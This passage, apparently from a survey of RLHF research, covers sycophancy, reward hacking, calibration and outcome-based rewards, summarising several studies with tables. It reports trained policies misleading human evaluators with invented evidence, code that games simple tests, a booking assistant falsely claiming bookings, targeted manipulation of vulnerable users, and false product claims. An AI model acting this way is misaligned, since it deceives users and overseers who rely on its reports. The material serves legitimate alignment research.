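The falsehood beat a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. On the Einstein question, such a correction would say only that he did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity. The falsehood usually lost to a correction that explained the user's mistake, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

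Crowdworkers made similar choices. Five people without internet access judged each pair, deciding which of two confident explanations to believe. They generally preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. None of them had written the prompt or claimed to hold the belief, so a preference for being flattered cannot explain their mistakes.

The comparison was uneven because there were 4,096 attempts at a persuasive falsehood and only one bare correction. Ordinary training rarely involves such an extensive search for a persuasive falsehood. But the comparison shows that raters' support for the truth depends partly on how well it is explained, and developers can improve explanations without finding better raters.

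The team also applied best-of-N selection with the reward model to a policy instructed to be sycophantic, and this made its responses more truthful on average. On the hardest misconceptions, though, about 75% of the selected responses still supported the falsehood, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always chose a truthful response when there was one. So in about half of these cases, the policy had written a truthful response but the reward model selected one that supported the falsehood.

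### Sycophancy before preference training

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Before that stage, developers usually apply *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much each stage contributes to sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three families of small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) whose developers had published a version from every stage.

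One of their three tests concerns accuracy. It measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user disagrees:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After imitation | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

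Preference training made two of the three models stand by correct answers more often. The other tests measured agreement with users' opinions and flattering advice about personal conduct. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions (11.7 points) came afterwards, from reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check.

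The team also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers, and confirmed that strengthening or weakening it could change how sycophantic the answers were. They then measured how strongly each dataset produced this pattern. Imitation examples and preference-training examples produced it about equally on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples. In all three families, however, the preferred responses produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, so raters or other judges were still rewarding something close to agreement.

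An early origin also does not rule out human preferences as a cause, because many of the answers that these models imitated were written by other language models that had gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not measure this indirect influence. Their models are also small, and none went through the classic loop with a separate reward model and repeated rounds of judgement.

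### Imitating the answers that raters preferred

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) also compared models before and after each stage of training. They first trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters to imitate the preferred responses in about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They then trained one version of each model with reinforcement learning and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

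The researchers measured truthfulness with the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell by 25% on average (apparently relative to the original accuracy, not in percentage points). Most of the fall came from the imitation stage, which already used human choices because the models imitated only the winning responses. In one pair that the researchers picked out as probably harmful, a user asks for the best-selling candy in the United States, and even the winning response doesn't name one.

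When Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju asked the models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements about groups of people, the rate of agreement rose from below 40% before training to above 80% afterwards, again mainly because of imitation. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to go along with whatever a user said. However, the models got better at recognising immoral actions. The share of wrongful acts they failed to object to fell from 56.8% to about 39%. Raters seem to have rewarded this consistently, so the training improved the models' moral judgement even though it made them worse at factual questions.

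The experiment shows that accuracy fell under preference training, but not how much approval rose, because the team did not ask people to rate the trained models. WebGPT and InstructGPT did better on truthfulness after training that included human feedback, but they started from a far larger model, and their raters received different instructions. This experiment's result applies most directly to small models trained on general preference data not selected for factual accuracy.

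### Accurate examples that taught a model to invent

One might expect a model to become more accurate by imitating more accurate answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found the opposite when they taught a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to write short biographies. An automatic checker broke each biography into separate claims and compared them with Wikipedia. The team produced one set of training examples with the model's own knowledge and another, more accurate set by letting the model look things up. After training, the model had to write without looking anything up:

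| Model | Share of claims correct | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Original, with documents to consult | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitates biographies written from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitates biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Prefers the more accurate of its own biographies | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
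| Prefers biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The model in the last row learned from the most accurate winning biographies but made the most mistakes. Lin, Gao and colleagues think this happened because those biographies contained facts that the model had not already learned. It could not learn thousands of facts about people from a few hundred examples, but it could learn that a good biography has many specific details. When it had to write about someone new, it made up the details.

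The same could happen with perfectly competent raters. Suppose a policy has never learned why most physicists won their Nobel Prizes, and raters reward it for naming the photoelectric effect in Einstein's case. The policy may learn that raters like answers that name a discovery, and then invent discoveries for lesser-known laureates. Raters who check every fact would penalize the invented answers, but to other raters they would look just like the accurate ones.

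The second cause the researchers identified was the reward. In the usual training procedure, rewards tend to favour longer, more detailed answers, and each additional claim is another chance to be wrong. A single score for the whole answer also gives accuracy little weight against helpfulness, completeness and tone. In their main experiment, the researchers used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, and a 70-billion-parameter model judged which of its own answers followed the instructions better. No human raters took part at that stage, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human feedback.

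Their remedy changes both stages of training. The model first sorts requests into those that need facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that do not, such as a story about a pig who goes to the Moon. For factual requests, it imitates answers that the original model wrote from its own knowledge, and for the rest it imitates human answers. In preference training, a second reward model looks up the claims in each answer to a factual request and gives higher scores to answers with a larger share of correct claims.

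Adding a separate check on facts and using training examples within the model's knowledge raised the share of correct claims in biographies by 5.6 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The two models followed instructions about equally well in an automatic test, with the new one winning 51.2% of the time. The new model was more accurate partly because it gave fewer details, or declined to answer, when it had little knowledge of a subject. Better raters alone would not have provided the fact check or the suitable examples.

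### An experiment on misleading people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both how often people approved of a trained policy's answers and how often the answers were right, which none of the studies above did. In their first task, reading comprehension, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it against two reward models in separate versions of the experiment. One had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

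The second task was programming. The team had no large collection of human judgements for this, so they first watched how people checked programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest available tests. This reward matched people's verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

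The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Readers had the passage and three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Correctness barely changed in any version, but people's verdicts did:

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
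|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row is the *false positive rate*. Wen and colleagues report that it rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, meaning percentage points. They calculated it on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the rise.

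Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' output. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it. The untrained reading model often contradicted itself or quoted irrelevant text, whereas the trained one kept to a single line of argument and invented evidence that seemed to fit. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code that still passed the simple tests people tried. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator spotted the mistake in the original model's program and approved the trained model's.

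In a control experiment, the team rewarded the models for being correct. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading answers.

### The story that the judge never saw

To build on this work, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll first repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. Reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained policies gave the same answer, either "A" or "B", nearly every time. The model that Wen and colleagues had published from before reinforcement learning already answered "B" on 88.5% of questions.

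A possible explanation is in the code, which gave the policy only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened passage still contained enough information to answer the question. It did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, with none of the passage. On most questions, then, the policy could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, which left little to reward besides how convincing the argument was.

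The critics then gave both models the full story. Llama 2 could not take in such long texts, so they used a newer base model, Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before it answered, instead of answering first and defending the answer afterwards. With all these changes, accuracy rose from about 49% before reinforcement learning to 72% after it, compared with about 50% in the original. The reward model's approval also rose.

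A further run, in which the critics kept the new base model and prompts but again withheld the full story, makes this harder to interpret. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the story mattered for learning the right answers. Yet accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the reward hacking had disappeared even without the full story. Either the newer model or the changed prompts must have removed it, but the critics did not test them separately. They argue that an effect that vanishes after such small changes is too fragile to reveal much about ordinary training. But the run also means that withholding the story was not enough by itself to produce reward hacking.

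The critique has other gaps:

- The critics did not repeat the human study. They showed that the reward and accuracy rose together, but not whether people would find the new policy's remaining mistakes easier to spot.
- They re-ran only the general reward model, while the 24.1-point rise belongs to the task-specific one. That model also judged without the story, so they expect it to have the same problem.
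- They did not retrain the programming model. They found that the policy saw an incomplete description for about a third of the problems and had limited space for its own code, which might have encouraged dense programs. They would be somewhat surprised, however, if this explained most of the effect.

### The reply and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the article from the reward model to imitate a real rater who lacks the time to check a long article for every answer. They said they had neither trained the policy to deceive nor rewarded deception directly, and that the reward model's flaws were not identical to those of the people the policy later misled. They added that many developers shorten texts because they lack the computing power for long ones.

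The critics also complained that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix to the 2024 version lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them, but that version doesn't explain why the story was left out or mention that the policy saw shortened passages.

The defence is reasonable for the reward model. People do judge long answers without reading the sources, and Lang's analysis of partial observation predicts that this causes problems. The defence is much weaker for the policy, because hiding the story from the policy does not imitate any weakness of a human rater. It takes away the text the policy would use to earn a reward by answering correctly. A company that trains a chatbot to answer questions about documents would let the chatbot read them. Still, the policy became more accurate when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, so the shortened passages probably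 contained enough information for some improvement.

Readers who had the whole passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after training, even though the policy had been trained with a judge that saw none of it. Persuasion learned against a weak judge can therefore also work on a better-informed one. If about half of the answers were wrong, the higher false positive rate alone would raise approval by about 12 points, more than the 9.4 points that the team observed with the general reward model. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different selections of questions, but it suggests that the extra approval went mostly to wrong answers.

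The programming result has also held up better than the reading result. The policy learned to pass two easy tests, and people who relied on similar tests approved its faulty programs. Nobody has shown that longer descriptions would remove this effect, and developers do use incomplete tests as rewards.

In the critics' best run on the reading task, accuracy rose by more than 20 points once the policy and the reward model could both read the story. This result fits the earlier experiments with summaries and quoted sources, in which feedback improved accuracy when judges had something to check. The disputed experiment does not show that standard RLHF leaves accuracy unchanged while making mistakes more persuasive. A fair test of the remaining question would repeat the human study with a policy that can read everything and a reward model that can read only part of it.

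### Training on simulated users

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can reward a policy for misleading people, but they consider this danger better established for feedback from users than for feedback from hired raters. Carroll co-wrote an earlier study of the danger with user feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), in which language models played the users and the simulated users' reactions supplied the reward.

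The trained policies reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. In one setting, a booking assistant told simulated users that it had made their booking when it had not. The users gave feedback before finding out, so the assistant earned approval that it might not have received afterwards.

The researchers then made only a small share of the users easy to manipulate. Even at 2%, policies learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly towards everyone else. Such behaviour would barely change an average over all users, and a check on a small random sample of conversations could easily miss it. A reviewer who read 50 conversations, for example, would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

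Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by mixing in ordinary safety training and by using another language model to filter out harmful responses. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the policies sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, or may reveal their vulnerability more plainly, so the experiments cannot show how often such manipulation would happen in a product. They do show a risk that a policy learning from its users can adapt to what each kind of user rewards. Using a panel of hired raters largely avoids this risk.

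## Experiments that reward calibrated confidence or wait for the outcome

A chatbot that cannot avoid mistakes can still warn users which of its answers are doubtful. The value of the warning depends on *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. Suppose two chatbots each predict the winners of 100 football matches and attach a confidence to every prediction (the figures are invented):

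| Stated confidence | Chatbot A: correct predictions | Chatbot B: correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 of 40 | none made |
| 80% | 32 of 40 | 12 of 20 |
| 90% | 18 of 20 | 58 of 80 |

Both picked 70 winners, but only A is calibrated. B's 90% predictions came true 72.5% of the time, and its 80% predictions 60% of the time. Researchers often summarise such gaps as the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each row. This error is 0 for A and 0.18 for B.

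A low calibration error is not enough to make confidence scores useful. If A were right 70% of the time and gave every prediction 70% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell its safe predictions from its doubtful ones.

### Confidence after training on human feedback

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the probability that the original model gave to an option closely matched how often options given that probability were right. The match was significantly worse after post-training. The two versions did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, and the post-trained one did much better on TruthfulQA, so calibration can get worse while accuracy holds steady or improves.

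The theory of RLHF suggests one reason training can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and options with those probabilities are right about 60% and 40% of the time. If A earns one point more reward than B, training raises A's probability to 80% at $\beta = 1$ and 97% at $\beta = 3$, even though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

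Later comparisons disagree about how general the problem is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model and finds that the one trained on preferences is significantly miscalibrated, while the original and the version trained only by imitation are better calibrated. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that post-trained Qwen3 models are better calibrated than the originals across model sizes. The damage therefore seems to depend on the post-training recipe, which differs between developers.

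The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had tested post-trained models only in that format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

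Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a more direct cause in reward models. They added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of each response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, even when the response was the worse of its original pair. When the team trained two language models against ordinary reward models, accuracy generally rose but calibration got worse.

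Their main remedy was to retrain the reward model to favour high confidence in preferred responses and low confidence in rejected ones. On a test of primary-school mathematics, this reduced one model's calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary training and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The method is easy to apply because it needs no answer key, but it ties confidence to raters' approval. If raters prefer the false claim that Einstein won his Nobel Prize for relativity, the retrained reward model will favour stating it with high confidence.

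Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including one that led a public ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged. Their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by 22.6% on average when only that answer was hedged.

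The researchers then removed the pattern associated with hedging from the reward models' internal activity. The corrected models scored the direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged wording higher where they had not. The models therefore contained some information about their own reliability, which the bias had obscured.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

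Crowdworkers respond to assertive wording too, but overconfidence can arise without any human preference for it. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that such guesses persist because the usual tests reward them.

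Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Even a random date, with a chance of about 1 in 365, is worth a try. If an error costs 1 point, the same 20% guess earns

$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.6$$

so "I don't know" is better. More generally, for a penalty $c$ and a chance $p$ of being right, guessing pays only if $p - (1-p)\,c > 0$, which means $p > c/(1+c)$:

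| Penalty for an error | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the tenth, a language model grades answers on a scale, and "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer containing invented facts. A search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

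One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer and the matching confidence threshold in each question. A good model would then answer more questions at a threshold of 50% than at 90%, and testers could check whether its error rate fell as the threshold rose.

Their argument mainly concerns how people test models, and they did not train a model under the new rules. They connect testing to training by assuming that developers favour whatever raises benchmark scores. In mathematics and programming, however, developers often use a right-or-wrong score as the reward itself, which gives the policy a direct incentive to guess.

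### A neutral reward for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned the rule with a penalty of 1 into a training reward. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong answer −1, and an admission of uncertainty 0. They trained another policy with a right-or-wrong reward, which gave −1 to everything except a correct answer.

Both policies learned from comparisons between their own responses to the same question. If one response is wrong and another declines to answer, the right-or-wrong reward scores them equally, so the policy learns nothing from the pair. The three-way reward scores declining higher than the wrong answer. But if the policy also produces a correct response, that response scores higher still, so the reward encourages declining mainly on questions the policy can't answer.

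The team trained on one set of factual questions and tested on four. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, when it had retrieved documents to consult. The last column is whatever remains after correct and wrong answers:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
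| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward reduced hallucinations, meaning wrong answers, by 28.9 percentage points, a relative drop of about 61%. It raised "truthfulness", which Wei and colleagues define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, by 21.1 percentage points.

The policy's share of correct answers fell by 7.8 points, while its share of wrong answers fell by 28.9. That is an improvement for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. The truthfulness score weights right and wrong answers equally, as the reward does, so the method was bound to score well on it. Someone who can easily check answers might reasonably prefer the policy that always guesses.

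The policy declined selectively. On difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, it declined 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the remaining 15.5%, while the policy trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on nearly all of them. Raising the reward for declining to half a point made the policy decline more often, and lowering it to minus half a point brought back wrong answers. Language models graded all these answers, and three different graders gave similar results.

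### Rewarding an honest probability

"I don't know" treats a 5% guess and a 45% guess alike, whereas a stated probability keeps the difference. The *Brier score*, which dates from 1950, grades such probabilities. If $q$ is the stated confidence and $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is $(q-o)^2$. For an answer with a true chance $p$ of being right, the average penalty is

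$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The stated confidence affects only the term $(q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.30 for stating 100%. Squaring is essential because a penalty equal to the distance between $q$ and $o$ would average 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, which would reward exaggerated confidence.

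*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gave a policy 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the policy states that confidence, it earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. The policy therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct, with an honest confidence. Writing an obviously false answer with 0% confidence avoids the penalty but earns exactly 0, which is never more than an honest attempt earns on average.

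Some other scoring rules that reward honest probabilities lack this second property. The logarithmic score, a common choice in statistics, has no upper limit on its penalty. Suppose the policy's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Under a reward that uses this score, giving that answer with 30% confidence earns about −0.31 on average. A deliberately false answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the policy would do better to be wrong on purpose.

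The researchers tested their reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the policy often had to work with incomplete evidence. They then tried the trained policies on six other sets of questions:

| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
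|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also reduced calibration error on unfamiliar questions, though confidence and accuracy still differed there by 21 percentage points on average.

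The comparison somewhat favours the new reward, because the policy trained only for correctness had not been trained to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to estimate how likely that policy's answers were to be right. This model's calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. So a developer can get much of the benefit without changing the policy's reward, but must run two models. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the Brier reward by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

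### Training on forecasts with known outcomes

These experiments needed an answer key from the start, but a forecast can be scored later, once the outcome is known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before a certain date and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of the Brier score. It saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating the questions would have taught it the outcomes.

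A larger run added 100,000 questions generated by a proprietary method from Lightning Rod Labs, the company where three of the five researchers work. The team tested the result on 1,265 later questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
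| Model after training (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model did slightly better than o1, a much larger model that is now outdated, though part of its lead may come from combining seven forecasts. Market prices were far more accurate than either model. These prices also reflect human judgement, but they come from traders who lose money when they are wrong.

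Training with a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts could still lead to dishonest ones, because the standard training method distorted the rewards. For each question, this method divides the differences between rewards by their spread. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the policy tries forecasts of 0% and 10%. If the event does not happen, the 0% forecast scores 0.01 higher. If it does happen, the 10% forecast scores 0.19 higher, which is enough to give it the better average score. After the division, both differences count equally, so the 0% forecast gets the higher average reward because it scores higher nine times out of ten.

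With the standard method, 39.3% of the policy's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. For example, it gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, which was unlikely but possible. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were so extreme, but the policy sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the team had to add separate penalties for that.

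Later projects vary the questions and the evidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) scores forecasts that name an answer, such as a person or a place, along with a confidence. Its score is Damani and colleagues' reward minus 1, so the incentives are the same. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) describe FutureWorld, a system in which a policy collects evidence on unresolved questions and receives its reward once they resolve. The policy's earlier training therefore can't have included the outcomes, but rewards can arrive only as fast as the events occur.

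In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the policy search the web for evidence, with filters to keep out anything published after the cutoff. After training on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, the policy scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is tiny for so few questions. If all the questions were yes-or-no, answering 50% every time would have scored better than both, at 0.250. The policy's more convincing advantage is that it cost only about 5% as much to run as the models it was compared with.

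### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Waiting for the outcome can also improve ratings. A user who asks a shop's chatbot for advice usually rates the advice before the product arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared training on immediate ratings with training on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

In the main task, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer can't. For training, a language model played the customer, chose whether to buy and compared conversations. In the immediate version, it compared them right after the decision. In the hindsight version, it first received some information about how the purchase had turned out.

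The researchers measured the customer's actual benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying twice as much as necessary scored 0.5.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it.

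Two hundred people then tested chatbots trained in each way. They rated the advice from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
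| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see no reason to prefer either chatbot. Real people took part in this test, but the ratings used for training did not come from real customers, so it is uncertain whether real ratings would have distorted the chatbot's training as badly.

Hindsight works here because a false claim can persuade someone to buy a television but cannot change its resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the simulator does not base the outcome on what the chatbot told the customer. But an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice. In the shop, the product table supplies the facts, whereas a simulator for medical advice would have to predict whether a treatment works. If it predicted wrongly, the policy would learn to recommend the wrong treatment even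 without an incentive to mislead.

Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing further. If training used the same rule, it might not correct a chatbot that talked a customer out of a good purchase.

### What people still decide

Outcomes determine whether a forecast was right, but people still choose the questions. Polymarket's questions reflect what people want to bet on, which may not be what a hospital or a government needs to know. Developers can also have language models write the questions. For one training run, *AlphaBet* (2026) used 52,183 questions that a model had drafted from articles from five news outlets. These questions cover events that journalists considered worth reporting, and a policy trained on them may forecast other events less well.

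Setting the penalty for a wrong answer requires a judgement about harm, so a penalty of 1 may suit a quiz and 9 may suit advice on drug doses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty depends on the application and the users, so they suggest stating it openly even if the figure is somewhat arbitrary. The Brier score has a similar limitation, since it penalises an overconfident forecast about a football match as heavily as one about an epidemic.

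Someone must also decide when a question counts as resolved. For a question about whether two countries will agree to a ceasefire, the rules must specify whether a six-hour truce is enough. In the *AlphaBet* run, a second language model helped validate the questions and extract their dates, so its mistakes could enter training as if they were facts.

A policy trained on correct outcomes can still become biased if developers select the questions badly. Suppose a developer in June collects questions about whether events will happen before December, and keeps only those that have already resolved. Nearly all of these will have resolved because the event happened, so a policy trained on them would learn to expect most events to happen. Turtel and colleagues avoided this bias in their test by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

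For some questions, the outcome comes too late to train on or never comes. A forecast for 2050 cannot be checked in time to train a policy today. A user who turns down a job on a chatbot's advice never finds out how the job would have gone, and no later event establishes whether a eulogy was moving or whether someone owed a friend an apology. An outcome also does not show whether the reasons behind a forecast were sound, and Xu et al. warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a policy to rationalise it. Developers who want to train on such matters still need someone's judgement, and a simulated outcome would only replace that judgement with the simulator's estimate.

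## Deployed systems that learn from their users

The developer of a popular product can train on its users' constant reactions without hiring raters or waiting to see how a forecast turns out. *Explicit* signals are judgements that users give on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Implicit* signals are actions that users take for their own reasons, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing a request or leaving, and the developer infers a judgement from them.

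Each signal can reflect accuracy, but it can also have another cause:

| What the user does | Explanation that concerns accuracy | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-up | The answer is right | The answer is friendly or agrees with the user |
| Presses thumbs-down | The answer is wrong | The answer is right but unwelcome |
| Keeps an edit | The code works | The user hasn't met the bug yet |
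| Rephrases the request | The answer missed the point | The first request was unclear |
| Pastes an error message | The new code failed | The fault was already in the project |
| Leaves | The answer settled the matter | The user gave up |

Collecting more reactions averages out stray clicks but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Users also judge replies to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect agreement to receive the highest reward in that setting. OpenAI included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in the reward for a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew, an incident covered in the next section.

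### Judgements hidden in chat logs

Few users press the feedback buttons, but many react to an answer in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user messages in about 110 real conversations. Later in a conversation, more than half of these messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Praise was rare, and most of the feedback was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out or correcting a mistake, or asking for something that was missing.

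Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In one of the two collections, from Chatbot Arena, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the chatbot do something it should refuse, and users encouraged it when it complied. Training on this praise would partly reward compliance with harmful requests.

Many users apparently complained about something they had not asked for, so their complaints were new instructions rather than evidence of an error. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write two new answers to each request that had drawn a complaint, one with access to the complaint and one without. A reward model given the complaint scored the first kind of answer higher in only 48% of cases. When it was given only the original request, it did so in 19%. Training on the content of complaints improved results on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex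 requests.

A developer with millions of conversations also needs a program to find the feedback in them. GPT-4o-mini was right 55.4% of the time when asked to sort the messages in whole conversations into positive feedback, negative feedback or neither.

### Training on accepted code

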